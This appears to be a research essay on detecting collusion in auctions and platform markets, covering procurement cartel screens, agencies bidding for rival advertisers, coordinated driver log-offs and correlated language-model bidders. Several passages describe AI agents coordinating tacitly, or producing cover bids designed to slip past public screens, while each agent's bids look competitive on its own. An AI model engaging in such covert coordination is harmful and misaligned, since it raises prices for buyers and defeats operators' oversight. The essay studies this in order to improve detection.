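Nobody seems to have published a test of cartel screens on bids from AI agents. Most of the screens need at least three bids, so they cannot be applied to the auction experiments by Fish and colleagues, which had only two bidders. Research on pricing algorithms has produced other tests, including one for auditing such algorithms in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025). That paper describes the procurement screens as a response to non-algorithmic collusion.

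The screens are likely to do badly against tacit coordination because they detect the effects of choosing a winner and protecting it, and agents that coordinate tacitly do neither. Suppose four suppliers' agents have each learned that undercutting leads to lower prices in later tenders. Instead of the competitive bids in tender C, they submit 130, 131, 132 and 133. The coefficient of variation is 1.0 percent and the gap ratio is 1, so the screen that flagged tender B does not flag these bids. A search for missing narrow losses would also find nothing, since the runner-up is less than 1 percent behind. A screen based only on variance would flag the bids, but it would flag tender C too. The two tenders differ in price level, which the platform can judge only if it knows what the work costs.

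False alarms could also become more common, because suppliers that use the same language model to estimate costs may submit similar bids without coordinating. However, *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) shows that agents sharing a model can coordinate while each one's bids look competitive on their own. Human cartels could also use AI. The formulas for the screens are public, so a cartel could ask a language model for cover bids that are as widely spread as honest ones. The Ticino firms did something similar through weekly meetings, although they imitated the pattern of costs rather than the spread of bids.

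Methods that don't depend on past cartels may be better at detecting unfamiliar patterns. *Who Are You?* (Silveira, de Moraes and colleagues, 2023) uses unlabelled data to flag cartels in Brazilian road maintenance, starting with an algorithm that groups tenders by their characteristics. With AI bidders, such a method might pick out an unusual group of tenders, but an investigator would still have to find out why they are unusual. A platform could also create its own test data without waiting for the first proven case. It could have language-model suppliers compete under its tender rules, with and without a reason to coordinate, and run its screens on the results.

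### Certificates of independent bidding

The OECD also recommends that buyers ask for a certificate of independent bid determination, in which a supplier declares that it prepared its bid without consulting competitors. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) point out in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* that the certificate cannot prevent firms from communicating but makes prosecution easier, because an authority may be able to prove that a declaration was false even when the effects of the cartel are hard to establish. The certificate also removes the excuse that a manager did not know the rules.

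A signed statement that a supplier bid independently does much less to prevent coordination among AI agents than among people. A supplier whose agent has learned to keep prices high by watching published results can truthfully sign that it has not consulted anyone. If two agents exchanged messages, the managers who signed might not know. The statement's usual wording also does not clearly cover a supplier that hires an outside company to prepare its offer and never asks who the company's other clients are, as the bidder did in *VM Remonts*.

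On a better certificate, each bidder would state which software vendor or outside firm helped set its price, whether that vendor or firm also worked for another bidder in the same tender, and whether it used other clients' confidential data. Many bidders could find out whether their vendor worked for a rival only by asking the vendor, which might refuse to name its clients. The platform could avoid this problem by asking every bidder for its vendor's name and comparing the answers. It would then know which bids shared a vendor before it ran any screen.

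## One bidder acting for rival advertisers in ad auctions

An agency that bids for rival advertisers can lower what they pay, even if the advertisers never talk to each other. At least one large search engine has recorded for years which agency placed each advertiser's bid. To get similar information, a procurement platform would have to ask its bidders who helped them set their prices.

Suppose three advertisers value an ad slot at €10, €8 and €3 in a second-price auction. If each bids its full value, the first wins and pays €8. If one agency bids for the first two and withdraws the second's bid, the first wins and pays €3. The second would have lost anyway, so it gives up nothing, and the seller loses €5. In a first-price auction, the agency could withdraw the same bid and offer just over €3 for the first advertiser. An advertiser bidding for itself would be unlikely to risk that, because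 it would not know whether the second would bid.

### Why outsiders bid less too

A search engine sells several slots on the same results page, usually in a generalised second-price auction. The highest bidder gets the top slot and pays the second-highest bid for each click. The second-highest bidder gets the next slot and pays the third-highest bid, and so on.

Bidding the full value of a click is no longer the best strategy, because a lower slot with fewer clicks can be more profitable if it is cheap enough. In the standard model of competition, an advertiser bids the amount at which it would be equally happy with its own slot at the current price and with the slot above at a price equal to its bid. If v is the value of a click to the advertiser, x the number of clicks in its slot, y the number in the slot above and p the next bid below, then

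bid = v − (x / y) · (v − p)

*Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions* (Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta, 2020) gives an example with five advertisers and four slots. The advertisers value a click at 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 (say, in euros), and the slots attract 20, 10, 5 and 2 clicks. The last advertiser bids €1. The fourth bids 2 − (2/5) · (2 − 1), or €1.60. By the same formula, the third bids €2.30 and the second €3.15, while the first can bid anything higher. The search engine earns 20 × 3.15 + 10 × 2.30 + 5 × 1.60 + 2 × 1, or €96.

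Suppose that one agency bids for the first and third advertisers, and lowers the third one's bid from €2.30 to €1.80. The third keeps its slot and still pays €1.60. But the second advertiser, which the agency doesn't represent, now pays €1.80 a click instead of €2.30, so its profit rises from €17 to €22. If it kept its own bid at €3.15, the first advertiser could bid slightly less and leave it with the top slot, where its profit would be only about €17. The second advertiser therefore lowers its bid to €2.90, and the agency's first client now pays that amount per click.

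The search engine's revenue falls by €10 to €86. Half of the loss comes directly from the agency's lower bid, and this half benefits the outsider. The other half comes from the outsider's reaction, which is the only reason the agency's clients gain.

Outsiders do not react this way in a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, the format Facebook used when the 2020 paper appeared. Each advertiser pays the value that the others lose through its presence, so an outsider does best to bid its full value whatever the agency does. The agency still costs the seller €10 in this example, because each of its bids affects the price of every slot above. But once the agency stops trying to look competitive, it can do more damage in the generalised second-price auction. Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta also find that competition between agencies does not reliably solve the problem, because bids may never settle.

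### Evidence from 71 keywords

In *Bid Coordination in Sponsored Search Auctions*, Decarolis, Goldmanis and colleagues (2023) looked for such bidding in the confidential records of a major, unnamed search engine. The search engine selected 71 popular keywords for which one agency bid for exactly two advertisers. The records cover 12 randomly chosen days in a three-month period around the start of 2011. They include each successful bid, the agency behind it and the ad's quality score, which measures how likely users are to click on the ad. The search engine ranks bids after multiplying them by these scores.

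An observer who saw only one auction could not have detected the milder form of coordination. In the example, an independent advertiser would bid exactly €1.80 if a click were worth €2 to it, and the observer could not rule this out even if they knew the true values of all the outsiders.

The first step of the method therefore uses many auctions for the same keyword. Rearranging the bidding formula gives the value that a bid implies:

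implied value = (y · bid − x · p) / (y − x)

The test statistic, J, is the implied value for the agency's lower-ranked client minus the implied value for the next advertiser down, after adjusting for quality scores. If all quality scores are equal, the example gives these results:

| Third advertiser's bid | Second advertiser's bid | Revenue | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| €2.30 (competitive) | €3.15 | €96 | 1.0 |
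| €1.80 (lowest that still looks competitive) | €2.90 | €86 | 0 |
| Just over €1.60 (lowest that keeps the slot) | €2.80 | €82 | −0.4 |

Quality scores change almost in real time, so under competition J should vary between auctions but stay above zero. An agency that always bids as little as it can without looking suspicious will keep J at zero in every auction. Real data do not fit these patterns exactly because advertisers do not know their exact scores when they bid, so Decarolis and colleagues calculated a 95 percent confidence interval for each keyword's median J. The interval was entirely above zero for 32 keywords, which they classified as competitive. It included zero for 36, which they classified as mild coordination, and was entirely below zero for 3, which they classified as a stronger form. In total, they detected coordination in 39 of the 71 keywords, or 55 percent.

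The middle category is rather broad. It includes any keyword for which the data cannot distinguish the median from zero, so it can count noisy data as coordination, or an honest client that values clicks about as much as the next advertiser does. As a check, the study calculated J for Yahoo auctions from early 2008, when agency bidding was probably still uncommon, and found a median clearly above zero, which supports the basic idea. Using the Yahoo median as the dividing line raised the share of coordinated keywords to 70 percent, but I give that figure little weight because many honest keywords would also fall below the median of honest auctions.

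The second step estimates what the search engine would have earned under competition. An outsider's value can be calculated from its bid using the formula, but a client's reduced bid gives only a range. In the example, the third advertiser's value must lie between €2 and €4, the values of its neighbours. Decarolis and colleagues took the top of each range, worked out the competitive bids and compared the resulting revenue with what the search engine had collected. For the 36 keywords with mild coordination, the upper bound on the increase in revenue was 7.9 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 10.4 percent. If values are instead at the bottom of each range, the agency bids as its clients would have done alone, and the search engine loses nothing.

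Lower payments by outsiders make up about three quarters of the estimated loss (5.8 of the 7.9 points). The study attributes this part to outsiders' reactions, but it splits the loss according to who paid less, which does not show whose lower bids caused the savings. In the example, the outsider pays less because of the agency's own bid, and the agency's client pays less because of the outsider's reaction. The 5.8 points are therefore better evidence that outsiders shared in the savings than that their reactions caused them.

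The records are now almost sixteen years old, and software sets far more of the bids than it did then, so the percentages are a poor guide to losses in 2026. They also cover only keywords with a shared agency, not search advertising as a whole. The true loss could be larger, because the method misses agencies that keep their clients apart, for example by giving them different keywords or audiences. Shared agencies were still common in the study's January 2017 snapshot of popular US keywords on Google. Of the 1,102 keywords with at least one ad from an agency network, 41 percent had two or more advertisers in the same network.

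### Platform bidding and value-maximising agents

Advertisers that use Google's Performance Max or Meta's Advantage+ also share a bidder with their rivals, but this bidder belongs to the company that sells the ad space, which earns more when prices rise. In *Algorithmic Competition and Informational Advantage in Digital Markets*, Decarolis, Pellegrinetti and colleagues (2025) combine experimental evidence with simulations of search auctions and find that platforms can use their superior information to raise revenue significantly at the expense of independent advertisers.

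Platforms can also influence what other companies' bidding software learns. In *Artificial Intelligence & Data Obfuscation*, Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues had Q-learning agents compete in simulated generalised second-price auctions. The seller's revenue was substantially and persistently higher when the agents received less detailed data about rivals' bids.

Unlike the advertisers in the 2010 records, many automated bidders try to win as much value as possible, such as sales, provided that the total value at least covers the total cost. Such a bidder will offer more than a slot is worth, because its gains on cheap slots can pay for losses on expensive ones. *On the Coordination of Value-Maximizing Bidders* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when several of these bidders coordinate in repeated second-price auctions. They follow the same rule as in the opening example,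 where only the client with the highest value bids and the others bid zero.

This saves money whenever another client would have set the price. But it can also backfire, because the remaining client may overbid and beat an outsider at a loss. Let v₁ and v₂ be the highest and second-highest values among the clients and d the highest outside bid. Every client's profit rises on average, whichever overbidding algorithm the clients use, if

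Δ = E[ max(v₂ − d, 0) − max(d − v₁, 0) ] ≥ 0

where E stands for the average over many auctions. With four clients, and with all values and the outside bid spread evenly between 0 and 1, Δ is 1/6, and each client gains at least 1/24 per auction. If Δ is negative, some algorithms do worse under coordination. For a widely used family of learning algorithms, however, the clients' total value in the long run is at least as high with coordination as without it, whatever Δ is.

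These results assume that the clients' values follow the same pattern. If the patterns differ, Guan and colleagues still show, under slightly stronger assumptions, that the group benefits, but not that every member does. An agency's agent might then sacrifice one client for the others, and that client would find it hard to notice. The effect on the seller is less clear than in the opening example, because value-maximising bidders may spend their savings on other slots.

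Entering only the strongest of several competing ads is harmless when they all belong to one advertiser. According to Jon Loomer's *Auction Overlap*, Meta does this so that an advertiser does not bid against itself. If an agency does it for rivals, J cannot detect it, because the test needs bids from both clients. The operator would have to look for missing bids instead, for example by checking whether two clients both bid often but almost never in the same auction. Even that pattern might only mean that the clients want different audiences.

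Similar bids are also hard to interpret. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) examines batteries in electricity markets whose owners use the same outside bidding providers. The bids are correlated, but possibly only because a provider's algorithm responds to the same information about scarcity for all its clients. To test for coordination, the study estimates the value of each battery's stored power and recalculates the market outcome for small changes in its bids. A bid that costs one battery money and benefits another client of the same provider would be much stronger evidence of coordination than correlated bids.

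### What ad exchanges' rules cover

Published rules for ad buyers focus much more on fraud and ad quality than on coordinated bids. In click fraud, bots or paid clickers click on an ad, and the advertiser pays for clicks that were never going to lead to a sale. When bids are coordinated, the seller loses money instead. The ads and users are genuine, so software that looks for fake traffic will not detect the coordination.

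Index Exchange's *Policy and regulations*, updated in February 2026, covers privacy, ad quality, malware and bot traffic filtering, but not coordinated bids. PubMatic's rules for buyers (2025) mainly concern the content and display of ads. Magnite's *Ad Quality Guidelines* allow Magnite to restrict buyers that repeatedly break its rules on ads.

Google's *Authorized Buyers Program Guidelines*, the rules for buyers on its exchange, give the company more ways to monitor them. Buyers that bid in real time must verify their identity and allow an audit up to once a year. They may not resell ad space to other intermediaries. None of these rules prohibits an agency from coordinating its clients' bids.

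Google's *Unfair advantage* policy for search ads prohibits advertisers from gaining "an unfair traffic advantage over other participants in the auction", for example by trying to show more than one ad for the same business in a single location. But two rivals with the same agency are separate businesses, and an agency that lowers their bids wants cheaper clicks rather than more of them. Google also requires agencies to keep a separate account for each advertiser, mainly because mixed accounts would distort quality scores. Under the Google Ads API policies, an agency needs a client's written consent to disclose that client's bids, but it can use one client's bid to set another's without disclosing either.

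Prebid, an industry organisation for advertising technology, has a clearer prohibition. Its *Antitrust Policy* forbids members to discuss or coordinate their bidding, strategy or pricing. The policy applies to Prebid's members and is not a condition for taking part in an auction.

Google's newest rule could help with detection, although the company introduced it for other reasons. On 31 August 2026, Google (2026) told developers to connect their tools directly to its advertising services instead of through shared intermediaries, citing fraud, data leaks and overloaded connections. PPC Land's *Google bans programmatic proxies from Ads API access* (2026) reports that the ban covers Model Context Protocol servers, which let language-model agents use outside tools. Intermediaries can apply for an exception, but they must keep permanent logs linking every automated action to a verified advertiser.

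Google can therefore more easily find out which advertiser an agent is acting for. It may not learn that two rivals' agents run the same software, because each can have its own connection. The ban also does not stop an agency from automating the accounts it manages.

Operators may monitor bids without publishing a rule on it. The search engine in the 2023 study had all the data it needed to calculate J.

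### May an operator forbid lawful coordination?

Decarolis and colleagues state in a footnote that the bidding strategies they study are proper under US and EU antitrust law. An agency is an independent company that decides how to bid for its customers. Decarolis and colleagues allow for exceptions, such as a hub-and-spoke cartel in which advertisers hire the same agency with the explicit intent to coordinate their bids. Rules on joint purchasing might also apply.

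The footnote probably states EU law with too much certainty. Under *VM Remonts*, an advertiser might be liable if it knows that its agency also bids for its main rival and promises both advertisers lower prices, because it could then foresee the coordination. An advertiser that knows neither fact probably would not be liable.

An operator can act even when no law has been broken, because it can set conditions in its contracts. Google already forbids one business from showing two ads in the same place, although doing so is not illegal. Banning agencies from serving rivals would be drastic, since seven networks handled much of the agency bidding in the US when Decarolis and colleagues wrote. A narrower rule could require an agency to bid for each client as if it had no others, and the operator could use J to help check compliance. But a dominant operator would have to be careful, because restricting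 how customers organise their buying could itself raise competition concerns.

Whether an operator should act depends partly on who loses money. A search engine sells its own ad space, so it bears the loss from coordinated bidding and already has a strong incentive to protect itself. Decarolis and colleagues suggest that lower revenue could reduce investment and eventually harm users, but advertisers pay less in the meantime and may pass some of the savings on. The possible harm to users is therefore a weak basis for legally requiring a search engine to protect its own income.

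On an ad exchange, most of the loss falls on publishers, such as newspapers. If the price drops from €8 to €3 and the exchange keeps 20 percent, the publisher loses €4 and the exchange €1. The publisher cannot see that a second client's bid is missing, but the exchange may be able to work it out from earlier auctions. The exchange therefore has good reason to check for common bidders and warn publishers, even if it accuses nobody of wrongdoing. A warned publisher could set a floor price of €6 and recover €3 of the lost €5, before the exchange's share. But if neither of the agency's clients wanted the slot, it would go unsold, because the remaining advertiser would pay only €3.

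## Drivers and fleets that withhold supply on ride-hailing platforms

Ride-hailing drivers can raise fares by going offline, because the operator's software adjusts fares to the number of drivers online. By contrast, an ad agency that withdraws a client's bid lowers the price for its other clients.

### How going offline raises the fare

An Uber fare has two parts, as Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020) explain in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*. The base cost depends mainly on the trip's distance and duration, as in a taxi. The surge fee rises when passengers seeking rides outnumber the drivers available nearby. It is meant to persuade some passengers to wait and more drivers to come.

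Suppose 100 drivers are waiting at an airport and 100 passengers want a ride at $20. Together, the drivers earn $2,000 before the operator's share. If 30 of them leave and the fare rises to $32, the other 70 earn $2,240. With 70 trips, the group earns more in total than it did with 100 as long as the fare is above $28.57.

The 30 drivers who logged off earn nothing, so they have little reason to do it. But unlike a power plant that holds back supply, a driver can return after the price has risen. If all 100 drivers log off for two minutes and return when the fare reaches $32, and 80 passengers still want a ride, the drivers collect $2,560 in total and each has a chance of getting a trip.

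Each driver is still tempted to stay online and take the first passenger. Schröder and colleagues study this temptation in a game with two drivers and an average of D passengers, where D is between 1 and 2. If S drivers are online and S is less than D, then

fare = base cost + highest surge fee × (D − S) / D

If only one driver logs off, the other is certain of a passenger at the higher fare, and the first returns to find a passenger with probability D − 1. If both log off, they return at the highest fare and share the passengers equally. With a base cost of $20, the drivers can expect to earn:

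| Passengers (D) and highest surge fee | Both stay online | One logs off | Both log off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and $9 | $15.00 each | $23.00 online, $11.50 offline | $21.75 each |
| 1.5 and $15 | $15.00 each | $25.00 online, $12.50 offline | $26.25 each |
| 1.8 and $15 | $18.00 each | $26.67 online, $21.33 offline | $31.50 each |

With two drivers, 1.5 passengers and a $9 surge fee, each driver earns more by staying online whatever the other does, so a plan to log off together fails. At a $15 surge fee, logging off pays if the other driver does it too, so the outcome depends on whether the drivers trust each other. With 1.8 passengers, logging off pays whatever the other driver does, so both may do it without coordinating. Such uncoordinated withholding is unlikely in a car park with a hundred drivers, because one driver logging off hardly changes the fare.

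### The evidence from Reagan National and elsewhere

By 2017, researchers had documented Uber drivers going offline together until surge pricing began. In *Hands on the Wheel*, Möhlmann and Zalmanson (2017) used interviews and forum data to study how drivers regain some control over their work. According to the University of Warwick's *Uber drivers are gaming the system and even going offline en masse*, the research covered drivers in New York and London and 1,012 posts on the forum UberPeople.net. One driver wrote, "Guys stay logged off until surge." Another warned that Uber would find out, and the first replied that the company already knew because it happened every week.

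This is good evidence that drivers tried to coordinate, but it does not show how often they succeeded. A forum post may be a boast, and drivers who post about beating the system are probably not typical. Slashdot's *Uber Drivers Gang Up To Cause Surge Pricing, Research Says* (2017) noted that the effect on prices was unclear and that Uber denied the practice was widespread.

The best-known case is from May 2019. WJLA's *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges* described a car park outside the airport near Washington where 120 to 150 drivers waited for the evening rush. They switched off their apps for a minute or two several times a night. One driver told the station that they did this five minutes before a plane landed and that the surge reached $10, $12 or sometimes $19 (Youn, 2019, *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing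 at Virginia airport*). At Schröder and colleagues' Washington rates, a five-mile, fifteen-minute trip from the airport cost about $16 without a surge, so these surges could roughly double the fare. WJLA later reported the same practice in other US cities, according to Complex (2019).

Schröder and colleagues looked for signs of withheld supply in Uber's prices. Between 31 May and 25 June 2019, they collected about 28 million price estimates for 137 routes in 59 urban areas, with a new estimate every 2 to 30 seconds. They subtracted the base cost to isolate the surge fee, then compared the fee at Reagan National Airport with the number of seats on arriving planes. Between 8 p.m. and 2 a.m., the fee repeatedly jumped and fell back, with no apparent connection to arrivals, even after they allowed for a delay.

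For the other routes, the researchers separated slow price changes, which follow traffic, from fast ones, which come from the surge fee. Routes in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, New York and Chennai had frequent, large price jumps like those at Reagan National. Johannesburg and Brussels airports had no significant surges.

The price data cannot show why the fee jumped. Schröder and colleagues acknowledge that confirming an artificial shortage may require directly observing which drivers were online. Passengers who wait for a surge to end and then all book at once might produce similar jumps. A simulation with 160 drivers reproduced the pattern under constant demand, but the simulated drivers followed a strategy that maximised their joint profit, so it does not show that drivers acting in their own interest would learn to coordinate.

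### What the companies say they do

Uber told Youn that the behaviour was neither widespread nor allowed, and that the company had "technical safeguards" to help prevent it. Lyft called it fraudulent and said drivers could lose their accounts over it. Neither company said how many drivers it had caught or how its detection worked. Zalmanson told Youn that only Uber could detect the pattern with near certainty.

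An operator can probably detect coordinated log-offs fairly easily. If 120 waiting drivers each log off about once an hour at random, an average of two will log off each minute, and the chance of ten or more doing so in a given minute is about 1 in 20,000. Random timing would not explain a hundred logging off at once, but a network failure or a strike could, so the operator would also have to check whether the drivers returned as soon as the fare rose.

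Uber capped the surge fee at Reagan National. Outsiders can check this because the fee jumps that Schröder and colleagues recorded there all stop at the same height. But the jumps continued, at least two weeks after Uber mentioned its safeguards. Schröder and colleagues argue that a cap can backfire if high fares drive many passengers away, because a small surge then earns drivers more than a large one. This seems less of a concern where drivers can watch the fare and return before it gets too high, as they said they did at Reagan National.

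A more promising change would be to count drivers who logged off in the last few minutes as still available. A two-minute absence would then not affect the fare, but the operator would react more slowly when drivers really had stopped work. Uber's surge algorithm is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it already does this.

Where drivers wait for airport trips in a virtual queue, the operator could also send anyone who logs off to the back. This would deter a driver acting alone, but if all the waiting drivers log off and return together, they lose nothing on average. The rule would still help, because a driver who stayed online while the others logged off would move to the front.

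The companies also penalise drivers. Rosenblat, in a piece for the London School of Economics, reports that drivers received warnings of deactivation for "manipulating" surge and were locked out for 10 or 30 minutes if they declined too many rides. A lockout takes a car off the road, so locking out many drivers at once could itself cause a surge. Drivers can show researchers their warnings, but only the operator knows how many it sends and how many are mistaken.

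### Apps that choose trips and fleets without drivers

Some drivers already use apps that accept or refuse trips for them, which lets them withhold supply without logging off. If a hundred drivers at an airport set their apps to refuse any trip below $25, the apps will refuse every $20 offer, and the operator may have to raise the fare. The drivers may have chosen $25 independently because lower fares don't cover their costs. But if $25 is the app's default setting, the app's developer has in effect chosen a minimum price for all of them, much like a single bidder acting for several competitors. To notice this, the operator would need to know which drivers use which app.

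An app that learns when to log off, or that arranges with other drivers' apps to do so, is hypothetical. Drivers at Reagan National Airport had to be in the same place to organise, and each had to trust the others to stay offline. Such an app would remove both obstacles, because it could arrange a log-off across a whole city and immediately detect any driver who broke the agreement.

Some robotaxis reach passengers through another company's platform. Waymo runs driverless taxis in cities including San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix (Willingham, 2026, *Uber, Lyft drivers in Massachusetts certify first statewide ride-hailing union*). In 2025, it began carrying Uber's passengers in Austin and Atlanta. On Uber's platform, Waymo is a third party whose software controls many cars.

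A large fleet may be able to raise fares on its own. A fleet with 40 of the 100 cars at the airport earns $800 when each of its cars carries one passenger at $20. If it withdraws 10 cars and the fare rises to $28, its other 30 earn $840. This is one firm using its market power, like the wind farm that offers less electricity. Coordination would require at least two participants, such as two fleets that had each learned to hold cars back as long as the other did.

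No public evidence shows that a robotaxi fleet has withheld cars to raise fares, alone or with another fleet. The incentive to do so depends on the contract, since a fleet that receives a fixed payment per trip gains nothing from a surge. If a fleet does share in the surge, the platform operator will find it hard to tell why it withdrew cars, because they may have needed charging or cleaning, or a fleet with its own app may have moved them there. The operator could ask the fleet to record a reason for each withdrawal, which would be much less practical with thousands of individual drivers.

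### A cartel or a strike?

Drivers also openly log off together. On 8 May 2019, shortly before the Reagan National story, drivers around the world switched off their apps for part or all of the day to protest against low pay and other conditions. In February 2024, drivers went on strike at ten US airports, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). WUSA9 reports another strike at Reagan National over pay and account deactivations.

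Striking drivers give up income to put pressure on the company, whereas the drivers in the car park stopped accepting rides for only two minutes, and passengers paid higher fares as a result. Their grievance was still much like that of strikers, as they told WJLA that they could not cover their expenses. The drivers' group Drive United defended them as working together within the companies' terms.

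Both groups have reason to worry about US federal antitrust law. It exempts workers who act together in a labour dispute, but courts have traditionally limited the exemption to employees, and Uber and Lyft generally treat drivers as independent contractors. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that self-employed lawyers in Washington had broken the law by refusing to represent poor defendants until the city paid them more. In 2022, however, a federal appeals court held that the exemption covered jockeys in Puerto Rico who had refused to race, whether or not they were employees, because the dispute was about pay for their labour. That court's rulings also bind federal trial courts in Massachusetts but not in Virginia, where Reagan National is. Drivers supply a car as well as labour, so it is uncertain how far the ruling would help them.

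Some states have given drivers the right to organise. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act Giving Transportation Network Drivers the Option to Form a Union*, which voters approved in 2024, lets drivers bargain collectively and act together for "mutual aid or protection". The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1340* (2025) gives them similar rights, and Illinois has passed a law that lets drivers unionise, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *Three States Pass Laws Allowing Rideshare Drivers to Form Unions* (2026). In May 2026, Massachusetts certified the first statewide drivers' union, which will represent nearly 70,000 drivers, who remain independent contractors.

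The Massachusetts and California laws rely on a doctrine that shields conduct from federal antitrust law if a state clearly intends to replace competition and actively supervises that conduct. An earlier attempt by Seattle failed after lawsuits, and the Massachusetts drafters responded by making the exemption and the state's supervision clearer, according to Agency Checklists' *Measure Lacked Formal Opposition But 46 Percent Voted Against It*. The protection covers conduct under the statutes, such as negotiations. Secret log-offs several times a night, with no demand to the company and no state supervision, probably fall outside it. US labour law generally does not protect a plan of repeated short stoppages, even for employees.

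In the EU, by contrast, the European Commission's 2022 guidelines on solo self-employed people (those who have no employees and work mainly with their own labour) treat those who work through digital labour platforms as comparable to employees. Their collective agreements on working conditions therefore fall outside Article 101, the EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements. The guidelines also cover a coordinated refusal to work if it is necessary and proportionate for negotiating such an agreement. A one-day strike for a pay agreement could meet that test. Switching off apps to raise fares for passengers on the next flight would be hard to defend, because the drivers are not negotiating with anyone.

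Neither approach covers a robotaxi fleet, because California's law defines a driver as a person who uses a personal vehicle and the EU guidelines cover people who rely on their own labour. An app developer that organises log-offs for its customers would also struggle to qualify as a union. In California, a driver organisation must have advocated for drivers for at least five years, or have an affiliate that has, and must give drivers democratic control if they choose it to represent them. Drivers do not necessarily lose their rights by using software, however. If a union called a lawful strike through an app that logged its members off, the automation alone would be very unlikely to turn the strike into a cartel.

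A general duty to detect and suppress coordinated log-offs would therefore be risky, because the operator would be policing people with whom it may be negotiating. *Rideshare drivers plan rally amid Uber, Lyft contract talks* (Solis, 2026) reports that Uber, Lyft and the Massachusetts union still disagreed over deactivations in November 2026. The operator's own pricing also raises an antitrust question, because it sets one fare for drivers who are supposedly competitors. A passenger challenged this as price fixing in *Meyer v. Kalanick*.

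The duty could also conflict with other laws. Massachusetts forbids companies to spy on drivers who are exercising their rights under the statute. The EU's 2024 directive on platform work, which member states had to implement by 2 December 2026, bars platforms from collecting personal data about people while they are not offering or performing work, and from using personal data to predict collective action. An operator can presumably still record when a driver logs off and returns, which it needs for dispatching, but it may not be allowed to read drivers' private chats or track their movements while they are offline.

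For individual drivers, the law could instead require the operator to prevent very short absences from raising the fare. That would protect passengers without identifying or punishing anyone, and drivers could still strike for a day. Fleets have no comparable claim to protection as workers, so the law could reasonably require an operator to monitor their withdrawals and report suspicious ones, as European energy exchanges do with orders.

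## What detection misses when agents share a model

An operator that suspects coordination can inspect one participant's prices, how several participants' prices relate, and what the agents write to each other or while working out a bid. The conduct test in American power markets uses one participant's offers, while cartel screens and the J statistic for ad agencies compare bids. An operator has the data for both kinds of test. It sees agents' messages only if they are sent over its own channels, and it normally cannot see their reasoning, which is held by the firms that run them.

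Testing each agent's history separately can miss coordination, because each agent's bids may look competitive on their own. The operator therefore has to compare agents, which is harder when rivals' agents behave alike only because they run on the same model.

### How similarly copies of one model bid

Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that the correlation between forecasting errors was 0.68 for two agents with the same model and 0.40 for two agents with different models. If N agents have an average correlation of ρ, their forecasts are worth about as much as those of

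N / (1 + (N − 1) · ρ)

independent forecasters. Ten agents with the same model are therefore worth about 1.4 independent ones, and ten with different models about 2.2.

The effect seems to be much smaller in bidding. In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu and colleagues deployed twenty models from nineteen developers with three different prompts each, and the sixty agents bid for 200 rounds in a first-price auction for simulated orders. They predicted each bid from features of the order, such as its size and urgency, and then measured the correlation between the parts of two agents' bids that the prediction missed. This residual correlation averaged +0.053 for two deployments of the same model and +0.0001 for two different models.

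These figures are for a temperature of 0.3, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers. Of the five temperatures tested, 0.3 was the only one at which the correlation between copies was clearly above zero, although the correlation declined significantly overall as temperature rose. It also varied by developer, from −0.05 to +0.17. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that copies of a model can bid alike, but weak evidence of how alike their bids are in general.

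Xu and colleagues contrast their result with *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which they say found error correlations of 0.77 to 0.78 between independently developed models. They explain the difference by saying that good forecasters all approach the same truth, whereas a bid has no correct answer.

Residual correlation also misses some shared behavior that raises prices for buyers. If copies of one model all overreact to a forecast of low wind, power becomes more expensive, but the calculation removes the similarity between them because it follows from the forecast.

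Agents may also behave alike when they come from different vendors or would profit from behaving differently. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that, in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weaker models from the same company. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites experiments by Ballestero and co-authors in which language models remained as similar as before when the payoffs rewarded divergence, whereas human players became less similar.

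### Ordinary bidders are already correlated

To decide what counts as suspicious, an operator must know how similarly participants bid when not coordinating. Xu and colleagues estimated this for Ethereum, a public blockchain on which firms called builders bid to supply each new block of transactions. The bids are public, and each builder has a lasting identity. The data cover 77,684 bids from 39 builders over 24 days.

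Xu and colleagues looked for a threshold that only 5 percent of honest pairs would exceed. If the unexplained parts of honest builders' bids were independent, a very low threshold would be enough, because over 20,000 shared auctions any pair's residual correlation would rarely exceed about 0.025 by chance. The actual threshold was +0.81, even after they removed pairs of identities known to belong to the same operator. It fell to +0.50 when they also removed pairs that submitted bids at nearly the same time, which they assumed shared infrastructure.

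Collecting more data barely helps. For 55 pairs with many auctions in common, increasing the number of auctions thirtyfold reduced the correlation expected from chance from 0.153 to 0.028, but the correlation exceeded by the most similar 5 percent of pairs fell only from 0.910 to 0.893. These bidders really do bid alike, perhaps because they react to information that outsiders cannot see.

In such a market, a correlation of +0.053 would be distinguishable from chance but not from the correlations among other bidders. Much stronger dependence could also go unnoticed. Xu and colleagues estimate that five bidders coordinating at the +0.50 level would cost the sellers 4.6 percent of their revenue.

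Other operators should not copy these thresholds. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that Ethereum builders do not run language models, so the experiment and the market data concern different kinds of bidder. Nobody has verified that the remaining pairs were honest, and undetected conspirators among them would have raised the threshold. An operator could repeat the measurement on its own market, where it knows more about who owns which account. It would still face false alarms, as procurement screens do, because 39 bidders form 741 pairs and a 5 percent error rate could flag about 37 honest pairs.

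### Testing whether a lower price would have paid

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes an audit that examines one seller at a time but does not rely on its prices looking unusual. The audit tests whether the seller priced as profitably as it could in the market it faced. A competing seller will normally learn to undercut its rivals when doing so earns more, so one that repeatedly passes up this profit may be protecting a shared high price.

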